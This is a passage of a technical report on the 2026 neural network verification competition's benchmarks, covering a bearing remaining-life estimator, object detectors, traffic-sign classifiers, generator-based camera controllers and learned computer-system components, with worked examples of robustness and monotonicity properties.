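In the certification process that Cofer describes, developers have to show that a trained network has no unintended behaviour, including instability. A counterexample to a stability property therefore counts against the network. Cofer treats a counterexample the same way in his discussion of a Boeing collision-avoidance network, which he and two colleagues analysed with the verifier Marabou. They showed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder that is dangerously close and flying in the same direction. They also found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which Cofer classifies as unintended behaviour. On his slide, he also asks how to improve the training.

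How serious a refutation is for the remaining-life estimator depends on the property. If a 5% error in two readings can double the estimate, the network is probably unfit for use. But when 16 readings change by 40%, the bearing may really be in a different condition, and an estimator that did not respond to the change would be of little use. The benchmark varies the size of the disturbance and the number of disturbed inputs, so an engineer could use the verdicts to find how much sensor error the network tolerates and compare that with the accuracy of the real sensors. This would be more useful than the total number of refutations.

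Violations of monotonicity are harder to excuse, because they mean that the network's estimate of remaining life can rise as signs of wear increase. Developers can retrain the network and check it again, which is practical if each check takes a second, or they can choose a design that makes violations impossible. MathWorks' *Building Confidence in AI with Constrained Deep Learning* recommends such constraints and provides code for them. One simple way is to forbid negative weights. Since a ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, the network's output then never falls when an input rises. Reversing the sign of the output gives an estimate that never rises as the signs of wear increase. Unlike the benchmark's local properties, this guarantee covers all inputs, and it needs no verifier. However, the constrained network can represent fewer functions, which may make its estimates less accurate.

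### The regulator's assessment and later use

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked with Collins on the same estimator and published the results in April 2023 as *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*. They studied whether formal methods (mathematical verification) could help developers meet the certification objectives in EASA's machine learning guidance. EASA concluded that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for a set of those objectives, and that the bearing estimator provided concrete evidence of this. It did not recommend any particular tool, and it wrote that the tools needed further development in scalability and applicability, especially for models with many inputs.

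The competition results are consistent with that reservation. The 62 instances are a selection that must fit into six hours, and the estimator is small by current standards. Another benchmark with Collins's name uses images, and its network has 1.2 million inputs.

The ForMuLA project used the estimates for maintenance on the ground, where mechanics can inspect a part before acting on them. This lowers the risk and may also lower the demand for proofs. Cofer suggests that regulators could treat a neural network as a black box and accept ordinary testing against its requirements when a failure of the software would have only minor consequences. For more critical functions, he would require a justification that the network has no unintended behaviour, with formal methods as one option, and would at first allow only simple networks with few sensor inputs. A remaining-life estimator that informed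 pilots in flight might need such a justification, and its 400 to 800 inputs may not count as few.

EASA used the ForMuLA results in MLEAP, a larger research project with Airbus Protect and two other partners on the approval of machine learning. EASA reports that the project's own trials covered speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones and visual inspection for maintenance, but not remaining-life estimation.

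Other engineers have since checked similar properties. Ducoffe's formula comes from work on surrogate models, networks that replace slow engineering simulations, and her slides cite ForMuLA on the absence of unintended functions. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), at the aerospace and defence company Thales and KTH in Stockholm, used Marabou to verify the local robustness of networks that detect faults in satellites. They intend the system to run on board the satellite, where repairs are costly and difficult. Both are closer to engineering practice than a competition is, but they are still development work, and neither documents verified networks in service.

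## Object detectors and traffic signs

An object detector takes a photograph and returns boxes around the things it finds, each with a label such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign". A driverless car or a drone may rely on one to notice obstacles, and a missed object can directly cause a collision. Even a thumbnail photograph contains thousands of numbers, because every pixel has separate brightness values for red, green and blue, whereas a bearing's sensors supply only a few hundred at a time.

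Four of the 2026 benchmarks concern detectors or road signs. The table gives the best tool's verdicts on each.

| Benchmark | Task | Inputs that vary | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yolo_2023 | Find objects in a very small image | up to 8,112 | 5 minutes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| cctsdb_yolo | Find Chinese road signs | 2 | 6 minutes | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Traffic Signs Recognition | Name the sign in a cropped photograph | 2,700 to 12,288 | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
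| collins_aerospace_benchmark | Probably object detection | up to 1.2 million | 1 hour | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The solve rates are all 80% or higher, yet on two of the four benchmarks no tool proved a single property.

### How detection becomes a property

A robustness property for an image classifier is simple to state, because the network outputs one score per class and the correct class must keep the highest score. An object detector outputs a list of boxes whose length depends on the image, so whoever writes the property has to decide which changes to the list are acceptable.

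The network in yolo_2023 is a modified version of YOLOv2, from a widely used family of detectors called YOLO ("You Only Look Once"). It divides the image into a grid of 13 by 13 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, 845 in all. Every box has 25 numbers: four for its position and size, one for the confidence that it contains an object, and 20 class scores. The network therefore always has 21,125 outputs, most of which belong to boxes with very low confidence. In a working detector, ordinary software discards those boxes after the network has run. It then removes duplicates by keeping only the most confident of several overlapping boxes, a step called non-maximum suppression.

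The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, applies the property to the raw outputs, before either of these steps. For an image x that shows an object of class k, it requires that

for every image x′ close to x, there is a box b with confidence above a set threshold and class k.

The property holds if every altered image has at least one box above the threshold, but it need not be the same box each time. If two boxes surround a pedestrian, some alterations may weaken one and some the other, as long as none pushes both below the threshold. A tool can often take a shortcut and prove that one particular box always stays above the threshold. To refute the property, it has to find an image in which every box fails. This is probably one reason why the benchmark has 66 proofs and no refutations.

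The property covers the most dangerous failure, an object that disappears. The network may still report objects that do not exist, and nothing in Ladner and colleagues' description limits how far the surviving box may move or shrink. A car that estimates the distance to a pedestrian from the lower edge of the box would need such a limit. Researchers usually compare two boxes by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. If a box of 10 by 10 pixels moves sideways by two pixels, the old and new boxes share 80 square pixels and together cover 120, so the ratio is 0.67. A stricter property could require the ratio to stay above 0.5. That involves multiplying outputs by each other, which version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format supports.

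Leaving out the later software can also hide errors. Duplicate removal is harmless if it only compares boxes of the same class, because the box it keeps still reports the right object. But some detectors compare boxes of all classes. Duplicate removal could then discard a "pedestrian" box with a confidence of 0.6 because it overlaps a "bicycle" box with 0.7. The pedestrian would be missing from the final list even though the tool had proved the property.

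### Proofs for a shrunken detector

α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances, and more than 50 of the proofs took about 2.2 seconds each. Times this uniform suggest that one round of bound propagation was enough, without any splitting. The harder proofs took roughly four to seven seconds. NeuralSAT and Vibecheck each proved 64 instances, so all but two of the proofs have support from two other tools. NeuralSAT was nearly as fast as α,β-CROWN on most instances, while Vibecheck needed between 20 seconds and two and a half minutes. PyRAT proved 50.

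No tool decided the other six instances. A somewhat longer time limit would probably not have helped much, since α,β-CROWN finished every proof in seconds and had an average of five minutes per instance.

The proposers made the network easier to verify in three ways. They replaced the backbone of YOLOv2, the long series of layers that extracts shapes from the image, with a much smaller network. They used adversarial training, in which a developer attacks the network during training to teach it to resist. They also added an ℓ1 penalty to the training objective, which usually pushes many weights to zero, and smaller weights pass on less of any change in the input.

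The image is also tiny, at 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 input values. The original YOLOv2 normally takes 416 by 416 pixels, which is 64 times as many values. Each grid cell covers 4 by 4 pixels instead of 32 by 32, so a pedestrian who is 80 pixels tall in the original format is 10 pixels tall here. Many newer YOLO detectors take 640 by 640 pixels, and a full high-definition camera frame has about 6.2 million values. The benchmark is good evidence that exact tools can handle the form of a detector's output, but much weaker evidence about detectors that can recognise a pedestrian at a useful distance.

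### A patch with two coordinates

An engineer can also keep the image large and restrict what may change in it. The benchmark cctsdb_yolo seems to do this. Its network has about 100,000 parameters, and CCTSDB is a public collection of Chinese street scenes for training road-sign detectors. Ladner and colleagues had not obtained a description from the proposers, but they report that only two inputs vary. These are most plausibly the horizontal and vertical position of a small patch, which would represent something like a sticker on a sign or dirt on a lens.

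Under this reading, the photograph and the colours of the patch are fixed, and the first layers of the network paste the patch at the chosen position before the detector processes the result. The network contains a "clip" operation, which limits a number to a given range, and this is enough to draw a movable patch. If u is the horizontal centre of the patch, its strength in pixel column i could be

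clip(2 − |i − u|, 0, 1).

This formula equals 1 within one pixel of the centre and falls to 0 at a distance of two pixels. A similar formula for the rows completes the patch. The property would then require the detector to still find the sign wherever the patch is placed.

Four tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV (from Vanderbilt University), each decided all 39 instances, proving 11 and refuting 28. Because only two coordinates vary, a tool can cut the space of positions into small boxes, as it does for ACAS Xu, where five inputs vary. This may be unnecessary if the patch moves only by whole pixels. An image of 64 by 64 pixels then has at most 4,096 positions, and a simple program could get a complete proof by testing every one, which would take very little time on a network this small.

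Each of the 28 refutations gives a position at which the patch defeats the detector. The 11 proofs each apply to one photograph and one patch, so they do not cover an attacker who can print a different pattern. The camera-based control benchmarks also reduce an image to a few variables, but they use a generator network to produce it.

### Binarised traffic-sign networks

After a detector has found a sign, a car still has to read it. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timişoara proposed a benchmark for this second step. Its networks receive a photograph already cropped to the sign and choose among 43 kinds of German road sign. In *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition*, Postovan and Eraşcu (2023) found only one earlier paper on verifying traffic sign networks. That paper used parts of the German dataset and small, fully connected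 ReLU networks. Postovan and Eraşcu argue that reasonable accuracy requires convolutional layers and therefore many more parameters.

The traffic sign networks are binarised, which means they store weights as +1 or −1 and can also reduce a neuron's output to +1 or −1. This suits a car's computer, where memory and power are limited. The largest of the three networks has 1.77 million binary weights, which take up about 220 kilobytes instead of the 7 megabytes they would need as ordinary 32-bit numbers. It correctly classifies 96% of the German test images, 88% of comparable Belgian ones and 82% of comparable Chinese ones. The network with the smallest input, 30 by 30 pixels, correctly classifies 82% of the German images.

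For each network, the proposers picked three test photographs at random. Every input value may change by up to ε, with ε equal to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, presumably on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. This gives 45 instances, each with a time limit of 480 seconds. α,β-CROWN refuted 36, Vibecheck refuted 22 and PyRAT refuted one. α,β-CROWN found 34 of its counterexamples in less than six seconds each, and the other two took 246 and 316 seconds.

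In Ladner and colleagues' list of runtimes, the time to a refutation falls from one instance to the next within each group of five, as one would expect if the instances run from the smallest ε to the largest. If so, α,β-CROWN refuted all 27 instances with ε of at least 5, eight of the nine with ε = 3, and one of the nine with ε = 1. A counterexample for one ε also counts for every larger one, so the 36 refutations amount to nine findings, one for each photograph.

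Five brightness levels are 2% of the scale, and few people would notice such a change. The networks are therefore fragile, even though two of them are accurate on ordinary photographs, and a developer who expected deliberate attacks should not use them as they are. The properties are less informative about bad weather or worn signs. The proposers mention shade, faded colours and changes of perspective as the dataset's difficulties, but a shadow that dims a sign by 30% lowers a brightness of 200 by 60 levels, four times the largest change the benchmark allows.

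### Why the sign function loosens the bounds

A binarised neuron applies the sign function, which returns +1 if its input is zero or more and −1 if it is negative. A ReLU bends at zero, but the sign function jumps. The difference matters when a tool cannot tell whether a neuron's input is negative or positive:

| Bounds on the neuron's input | Bounds after a ReLU | Bounds after the sign function |
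|---|---|---|
| −3 to 5 | 0 to 5 | −1 to 1 |
| −0.3 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 1 |
| −0.03 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.05 | −1 to 1 |

Allowing only smaller changes to the image narrows the bounds on a ReLU's output, but the output of a sign function stays completely uncertain until the range of its possible inputs lies entirely on one side of zero.

Sloping lines help a lot with ReLUs, but they do not remove the problem for the sign function. If the input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the best sloping upper line is 1 + 2z/|l|, and the best lower one is −1 + 2z/u. At z = 0 these lines are 2 apart, however narrow the range. They also get steeper as the range shrinks. For l = −0.03, the upper line has a slope of about 67, so it multiplies any looseness in the earlier bounds by about 67. A tool can use flat lines at −1 and 1 instead, but it then loses the connection between the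 neuron's output and the image.

The uncertainty spreads from layer to layer. Suppose a neuron adds 100 values, each +1 or −1, and ten of them are uncertain. If the 90 known values add up to 6, the total can be anywhere from −4 to 16, so the neuron's sign is uncertain too. Ten uncertain ReLUs with outputs between 0 and 0.05 would have widened the range of the total by only 0.5. Splitting still works in principle, because each neuron becomes a constant once the tool has fixed its sign, but there may be far too many uncertain neurons to split.

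The jump also hampers attacks. A standard attack calculates how the output would respond to a slight change in each pixel and moves the pixels accordingly. The sign function is flat on both sides of zero, so the calculated response is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to move the pixels. An attacker can get around this by treating the function as smooth in this calculation only, as developers do when training binarised networks. The zero response may explain why SuperSimple's basic attack found none of the 36 counterexamples, although missing support for some operation would leave the same blank cells.

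Other methods suit binarised networks better. If a neuron has nine inputs, each +1 or −1, it returns +1 exactly when at least five of them match its weights. Logic solvers can handle such counting rules without enclosing anything between lines. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) describes earlier work that translated binarised networks into Boolean logic and scaled to medium-sized image classifiers. Other researchers extended the verifier Marabou with constraints for the sign function and verified a network that mixed binarised and ordinary layers. Pixel brightness is not binary, so a purely logical method needs extra work for the first layer. Still, the lack of proofs in 2026 may be due more to general-purpose tools being built around ReLUs than to binarised networks themselves.

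### Six refutations on a full-sized image

The Collins Aerospace benchmark is the closest of the four to the size of detectors in practical use. Its network has 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs, and is very probably a small version of YOLOv5, a popular detector. The smallest YOLOv5 has about 1.9 million parameters and normally takes colour images of 640 by 640 pixels, which have 1,228,800 values. The network also contains a squaring operation, which YOLOv5 uses to calculate the width and height of its boxes. Ladner and colleagues had no description of this benchmark either, so it is unclear from the competition's report which objects the network detects and what the exact property is.

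The six instances had an average time limit of one hour. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and n2v (a newer tool from Vanderbilt University) refuted all six, and NNV refuted two. Searching for counterexamples on an image of this size is therefore practical with any of several tools.

Large images give an attacker an advantage. Consider a simple score that adds up all the inputs, each multiplied by its own weight w. If every input may change by up to ε, the score can change by as much as

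ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If a detector's score were a weighted sum of its inputs, with every weight equal to 0.0001, changing each input by up to ε = 0.01 could change the score by at most 0.008 for the 8,112 inputs of yolo_2023 and 1.2 for the 1.2 million inputs of the Collins network. Real detectors are not this simple, and networks with more inputs often have smaller weights. But the largest possible change determines both how far an attack can push the score and how wide a tool's bounds must be, so a bigger image can make a property more likely to be false and harder to prove when it is true.

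Every property in the detector benchmark was false, as in the ACAS Xu monotonicity benchmark, so the six refutations do not show that tools cannot prove anything about a detector of this size. The traffic-sign benchmark is only slightly more informative. It had at most nine true properties, and the tools proved none of them. Size alone does not rule out proof, since α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances for VGGNet16, a far larger image classifier, although some of those instances let only a few pixels vary.

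A benchmark that measured what tools can prove would include several sizes of disturbance for each image, starting with one small enough for the tools to succeed. The results would then give, for each image, the largest disturbance that a tool could prove harmless and the smallest that it could show to be harmful, and the gap between them would measure what the tools still cannot settle. The traffic-sign benchmark has the right structure, with five values of ε for each photograph, but even the smallest was too large for the tools. Lowering ε below 1 would make proofs easier but nearly worthless, because an ordinary image file stores brightness in whole steps. Letting fewer pixels vary, or training the networks to resist attacks as the proposers of yolo_2023 did, would probably be more useful.

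### Probabilistic guarantees for whole detectors

Some researchers have given up exact answers to handle larger networks. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, use a probabilistic method and aim to certify the full pipeline rather than a reduced network. They study what they call object disappearance, in which a small change to the image makes a detector miss a real object. The yolo_2023 property forbids this failure.

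The competition tools have moved in the same direction. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), NNV's developers describe adding a method based on conformal prediction. They say it handles large networks and inputs better but provides only probabilistic guarantees. In 2026 n2v offered a similar method, and the latest version of NNV also covers networks that classify videos.

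Conformal prediction derives a guarantee from random samples. Suppose an engineer makes 999 randomly disturbed copies of a photograph, runs the detector on each, and finds that its confidence score for a pedestrian never drops by more than 0.12. If the engineer makes one more copy in the same way, the chance that the score drops by more than 0.12 on that copy is at most 1 in 1,000. The calculation does not depend on the number of pixels or on the functions inside the network, so the test can also include the software that runs after the network. Most of the computing time goes to running the detector 999 times.

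Such a guarantee may be enough for random disturbances like sensor noise, provided the samples resemble the noise of the real camera. It is a poor defence against an attacker, who does not choose at random. Suppose a patch hides a sign from the detector at only one of 4,096 possible positions. The 999 random trials would miss that position 78% of the time, and the engineer would then report that the detector is very reliable. An exact tool that checked all the positions would find the fault.

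## Camera-based control with the image reduced to a few variables

An aircraft that steers itself along a runway by camera has to turn back towards the centreline whenever it drifts. This requirement concerns the aircraft's position and heading, but the network that steers it receives an image. To state the requirement in pixels, an engineer would have to describe every image that the camera could record from a given position, with all the possible shadows, skid marks and worn paint. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) note in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that no established method does this. Robustness properties avoid the problem by allowing only small changes to the pixels of one photograph, so they don't cover a skid mark, which changes a few pixels a lot.

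*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) proposed training a second network to generate the images. (Sydney Katz led this work, and Guy Katz led Reluplex.) Two of the 2026 benchmarks apply the idea to camera images. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, also involves a moving camera but bounds every pixel. The table lists the best tools' verdicts.

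| Benchmark | Task | Inputs that vary | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | Steer a taxiing aircraft | 4 | 15 minutes | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| cGAN | Read the distance to a vehicle ahead | 5 | 17 minutes | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| MetaRoom | Name an object in a room | up to 5,376 | 3.5 minutes | 93 | 6 | 1 |

### From four numbers to a steering angle

In the taxiing system that Katz and colleagues studied, a camera on the right wing of a small Cessna photographs the runway. Software crops the picture, converts it to greyscale and shrinks it to 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 brightness values. A network then estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, the angle between its direction and the runway's. A fixed formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle:

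φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

An aircraft that is 2 metres to one side and points 5 degrees further away gets a steering angle of −3.7 degrees, which turns it back.

The second network, called the generator, takes p, θ and two latent variables and returns an image of 128 pixels. The latent variables are extra inputs that account for differences between images with the same p and θ, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, as part of a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN). Another network in the cGAN, the discriminator, learns to distinguish training images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as training images.

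The generator's 128 outputs then become the controller's 128 inputs. The generator and controller together form a single network with four inputs, and the image is one of its middle layers. A verification tool can check whether a statement such as "whenever the aircraft is between 2 and 3 metres to the right and points straight ahead, it steers left" holds for every value of the latent variables.

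A two-pixel camera shows what the tool gains. Suppose the left pixel has brightness z + p and the right one z − p, where p is the position and z is the overall light level, and the controller estimates the position as half the difference. If p lies between −1 and 1 and z between 2 and 4, each pixel lies between 1 and 5. A tool given only these pixel ranges has to allow any estimate from −2 to 2, because it must include the case where the left pixel is 5 and the right is 1, even though no position in the range produces that image. In the joined network, z cancels out, and a tool that carries formulas through the layers gets the correct range of −1 to 1.

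### LinearizeNN: a band around a linear model

ArjomandBigdeli and Bak, both at Stony Brook University, proposed LinearizeNN for the 2024 competition. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the idea came from their own research, in which they had approximated the taxiing controller with a set of linear models. Each model applies to one region of the inputs and has a margin for error. Linear models are much easier than a neural network to follow through time, but they are a safe substitute only if the network never leaves the margin. The benchmark checks this for each region:

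for every x in the region: Ax + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + U.

Here x contains the two state variables and the two latent variables, f is the joined network, Ax + b is the linear model, and L and U are the lower and upper margins. Suppose the model for one region is −0.7p − 0.4θ, with a margin of 0.5 on either side. At p = 2 and θ = 5 the model gives −3.4, so the network's steering angle must be between −3.9 and −2.9, whatever the latent variables are.

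Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB format could not express a limit that changes with the input. The proposers got around this by adding a connection that copies the inputs to the end of the network, and a final layer that combines them with the output. The network then calculates f(x) − Ax − b, and the property only has to compare the result with two fixed numbers. Version 2.0 supports linear constraints, so new benchmarks should not need the workaround.

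Nine tools decided all 60 instances in 2026, though one of them, SobolBox, relies on sampling for its proofs. PyRAT took at most 1.6 seconds per instance and less than a minute for the whole benchmark, whose time limits total 15 hours. Even without a graphics processor, nnenum took only two and a half minutes for its slowest proof. SuperSimple, which does not split, decided only 15 instances, so splitting seems to matter as much here as for ACAS Xu.

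The single refutation means that one margin was too narrow, which is not necessarily a fault in the controller. The engineers can widen the margin or use a smaller region. The 59 proofs show that the linear models are accurate enough in their regions, but they don't show that the aircraft stays on the runway. Katz and colleagues did prove this for generated images, from any starting point on the runway with a reasonably small heading error, by following the aircraft from one time step to the next.

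### cGAN: reading the distance to a vehicle

The generator in the cGAN benchmark produces an image of the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. Its five inputs are the distance to that vehicle and four noise values that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image and scores how real the image looks. The property requires the estimate to be close to the input distance. For example, if the input distance is between 19.5 and 20.5 metres and the noise values stay within small ranges, the estimate might have to be between 19 and 21 metres.

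This second network is the discriminator trained with the generator, not the controller of a car. A proof therefore shows that the two networks are consistent with each other, but both could be wrong. For example, the property would still hold if the generator rendered a vehicle at 20 metres as a real camera would record it at 25, and the discriminator had learned to estimate 20 metres from such images. A refutation is also ambiguous, because either network could be at fault. The benchmark suits its stated purpose of testing the robustness of generative networks, but it is weak evidence about driving.

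α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each decided 20 of the 21 instances, with 8 proofs and 12 refutations. Every instance got an answer from at least one exact tool. Most refutations took α,β-CROWN about half a second, while its proofs took from roughly six seconds to more than four minutes.

CORA and NNV proved all 59 true properties in LinearizeNN but none in cGAN, although cGAN has only one more input. The likely reason is the size and design of the cGAN networks. They have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, generate images of up to 64 by 64 pixels, and include vision transformers, which compare patches of an image by multiplying values that both depend on the input. Having few inputs limits how many boxes a tool has to examine, but the tool still has to calculate tight bounds through the whole network for each box.

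The approach also works for images unrelated to driving. In another 2026 benchmark, from the developers of the verifier Marabou, a generator slants a handwritten digit and a classifier has to recognise the result. Six tools decided all 72 instances, proving 64 and refuting 8.

### MetaRoom: bounds on every pixel

MetaRoom concerns an indoor robot that has to recognise 20 kinds of object while its camera moves. The benchmark uses a dense three-dimensional scan of each scene to calculate the image from any camera position, so it doesn't need a trained generator. Each instance moves the camera slightly along one axis or rotates it about another, and gives each pixel a range from the lowest to the highest value it takes during that motion. The property requires the classifier to give the right label for every image within those pixel ranges.

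α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright each decided 99 of the 100 instances, proving 93 and refuting 6, and no tool decided the last one. Nearly all of α,β-CROWN's proofs took less than a second. However, the movements are as small as 0.00001 metres, a fraction of the width of a human hair. A robot travelling at half a metre per second covers that distance in 20 microseconds. The rotations are similarly tiny, at around 0.00025 degrees.

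Larger movements quickly become difficult in this format. When the camera moves, a pixel at the edge of a chair may switch from the chair's colour to the wall's, so its range must include both. The property lets each such pixel vary independently, as in the example with two pixels, so it also covers images that mix the two colours in patterns no camera position produces. The proofs still hold for the real movement, since the ranges contain all the real images. But a counterexample may be one of the impossible images, so some of the six refutations may not correspond to any camera position at which the robot fails.

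Since only one camera coordinate changes, an engineer could verify a longer movement by splitting it into short pieces and proving each one separately. If each proof covers 0.00001 metres in each direction, 500 of them cover a centimetre. At less than a second each, the proofs would take under ten minutes, plus the time to calculate the pixel ranges, provided that all 500 succeed.

### What the generator leaves out

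A proof that uses an image generator covers only the images the generator can produce. If it never produces a wet runway, the proof does not apply to wet runways, even when the aircraft's position and heading are within the verified range. The generator for the taxiing system was trained on simulated images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

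They did measure how well the generator covered its own training images. For each training image o, taken at state s, they calculated the distance to the nearest image that the generator G could draw for that state:

distance(o) = the minimum over all latent values z of ‖o − G(s, z)‖.

Changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1, and so does changing all 128 pixels by about 9% of the brightness range. The generator's *recall* is the share of training images that lie within a chosen distance of an image it can generate. A verification tool can find the smallest distance to a guaranteed precision, so a large result means that the generator cannot closely reproduce the image, not that the search missed a closer match.

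The verification tools needed a small generator made of ReLUs, and Katz and colleagues tried two ways to train one. When they trained it directly against a discriminator, recall was poor, and the generator seemed to draw only the gaps between the dashes of the centreline. A proof based on it could have been correct without covering any view of the runway that included a dash. When they trained it to imitate a larger generator instead, the distances between real and generated images were much smaller, and the worst image differed from the real one by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge.

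The generator also produced images with unrealistic artefacts at the extremes of the latent variables, which can make a true requirement look false. Katz and colleagues therefore narrowed the latent range from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8], after checking that this hardly reduced recall. LinearizeNN also uses the narrower range.

Recall is a limited measure of safety. Katz and colleagues calculated it on the images that the generator had learned from, which is a favourable test, and a small distance in pixels does not guarantee a small change in steering. They suggest that future work combine the generator with pixel noise. If every real image were within distance r of a generated one, a proof that allowed any noise up to r would cover all the real images, but it would have to handle 128 more varying inputs.

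Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, tried to narrow the gap with a better generator. They gave each latent variable a physical meaning, such as the lighting, and recorded its value for every training image. The state fixes the geometry of the scene, and the latent variables can only rescale and shift its appearance. An engineer can then say which lighting conditions a proof covers, whereas a range of −0.8 to 0.8 for an unnamed latent variable corresponds to no particular conditions. They compared their generators, which they call world models, with earlier ones on images held out of training. Lower pixel error is better, and a structural similarity of 1 means two images are identical.

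| Scene | Generator | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | earlier, small | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | world model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Emergency braking, greyscale | earlier | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Emergency braking, greyscale | world model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Emergency braking, colour | earlier | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
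| Emergency braking, colour | world model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The improvement is largest for the road scenes, where the earlier generators reproduced the average brightness but lost most of the structure. The world model's smaller size also helps, because the earlier colour generator led to a verification problem too large for the memory of a data-centre graphics processor. With the world model, Akinwande and colleagues settled over 80% of the starting distances and speeds in 550 hours of processor time. The total is large mainly because they divided the starting conditions into 10,000 small regions and analysed about 8,200 of them. Each took four minutes on average, which is within the time limits of many competition instances.

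They obtained that result with a simpler distance-reading network than the original benchmark's. In a separate test with a fixed limit of 10 processor-hours, they verified 120 small regions of starting conditions with the simpler network and 10 with the original. But the simpler network was less accurate: its distance estimates were off by 0.38 metres on average, compared with 0.17 for the original.

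All the training and test images came from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their generator to a real camera. They propose training on real camera images next, to see how similar the accuracy is.

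## Computer systems: database indexes, query planning and video streaming

Databases and video players make predictions, such as where a record is stored on a disk or how fast the next piece of a film will download. Programmers used to write the rules for these predictions by hand, and researchers have trained neural networks to replace some of those rules. The benchmark NN4Sys ("neural networks for computer systems") covers three such tasks. Its inputs are keys, query conditions and download speeds rather than pixels, so engineers can state many requirements directly.

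### Three predictions

A database index finds a record from its key, such as a customer number or a timestamp. The records are sorted by key, and the usual index, a B-tree, narrows down a record's position through a few levels of selected keys. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that a B-tree is already a model that predicts a position with a limited error. If it holds only every nth key, its answer can be off by up to n − 1 places (*Benchmarking Learned Indexes*, 2020). A learned index makes the same prediction with a trained model, which can take much less computation. For example, if a million keys run from 1,000,000 upwards without gaps, one subtraction gives the position. But if the prediction is far off and the program searches only near the predicted position, it will miss a record that exists.

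Cardinality estimation predicts how many rows a query will return, and the database uses the estimate to plan the query. If the estimate is ten matching customers, the database may look up each one's orders separately, but if it is a million, the database should read the whole table of orders once. A bad estimate can make the query many times slower, but it doesn't change the result.

Adaptive bitrate algorithms choose the resolution of the next chunk of a video. A poor choice blurs the picture on a fast connection or makes the video stop repeatedly on a slow one.

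### Limits on the error

Bounding a learned index's error on keys already in the database needs no verification tool. Kraska and colleagues run the model on every key and record its worst errors. Their optimised code ran simple models in about 30 nanoseconds, so checking 200 million keys would take about six seconds.

People also search for keys that are not in the database. A request for all log entries since midnight needs the position where midnight would be, even if no entry has exactly that timestamp. Training does not constrain the network between two existing keys, so its prediction there could be anything. He, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Neural Network Verification for Systems with NN4SYSBENCH*, therefore state a property for each gap. If K₁ and K₂ are neighbouring keys at positions p and p + 1, F is the network and ε is the permitted error, then

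for every k from K₁ to K₂: p − ε ≤ F(k) ≤ p + 1 + ε.

With p = 500 and ε = 10, the prediction for any key in the gap must lie between 490 and 511. Each check is easy because only one input varies, but the benchmark's database has 150,000 keys and needs about as many checks. When He and colleagues tried between 1 and 800 checks at a time, the running time grew in proportion to the number of checks.

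For cardinality estimation, the limits on the network's estimate can come from the database. Suppose 12,000 films date from before 2015 and 15,000 from before 2020. For any cutoff year in between, the estimate must lie between 12,000 and 15,000. The network has 154 inputs, but fewer than ten can vary in a property, because the others encode which tables and columns the query uses.

Video streaming has no single correct answer to compare with, so the property only rules out choosing the lowest resolution when download conditions are good or the highest when they are bad. A network that always chose a middle resolution would pass.

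### Monotonicity and the doubled network

Widening a search should never lower the estimated number of rows, and a better connection should never lower the resolution. Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *NN4SysBench*, define this monotonicity for a network f as

for all x and x′ in the region: if xᵢ ≥ x′ᵢ for every i, then f(x) ≥ f(x′).

Because the first version of the VNN-LIB format could describe only one run of a network, Lin and colleagues place two copies side by side. The combined network takes both inputs and returns the difference between the outputs,

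g(x, x′) = f(x) − f(x′),

so monotonicity becomes a limit on one output of one network. The price is twice as many inputs, 308 instead of 154 for cardinality estimation and 96 instead of 48 for video.

The old format also could not require one input to be larger than another. The benchmark's example works around this by giving each year its own fixed range, on either side of 2015. Its two queries are identical except for the cutoff year, which is below 2015 in the first and above 2015 in the second, so every pair is in the right order. The example requires that g not exceed zero.

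This leaves out pairs on the same side of the line, such as 2012 and 2014. Since years are whole numbers, 49 dividing lines would cover every pair in a 50-year range. Download speeds vary continuously, so no finite number of lines can cover every pair. An engineer could instead write the larger input as x + d, make d an extra input that is never negative, and require f(x + d) − f(x) to be at least zero. Version 2.0 of the format, which the monotonic ACAS Xu benchmark uses, needs neither workaround.

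### One network instead of a tree

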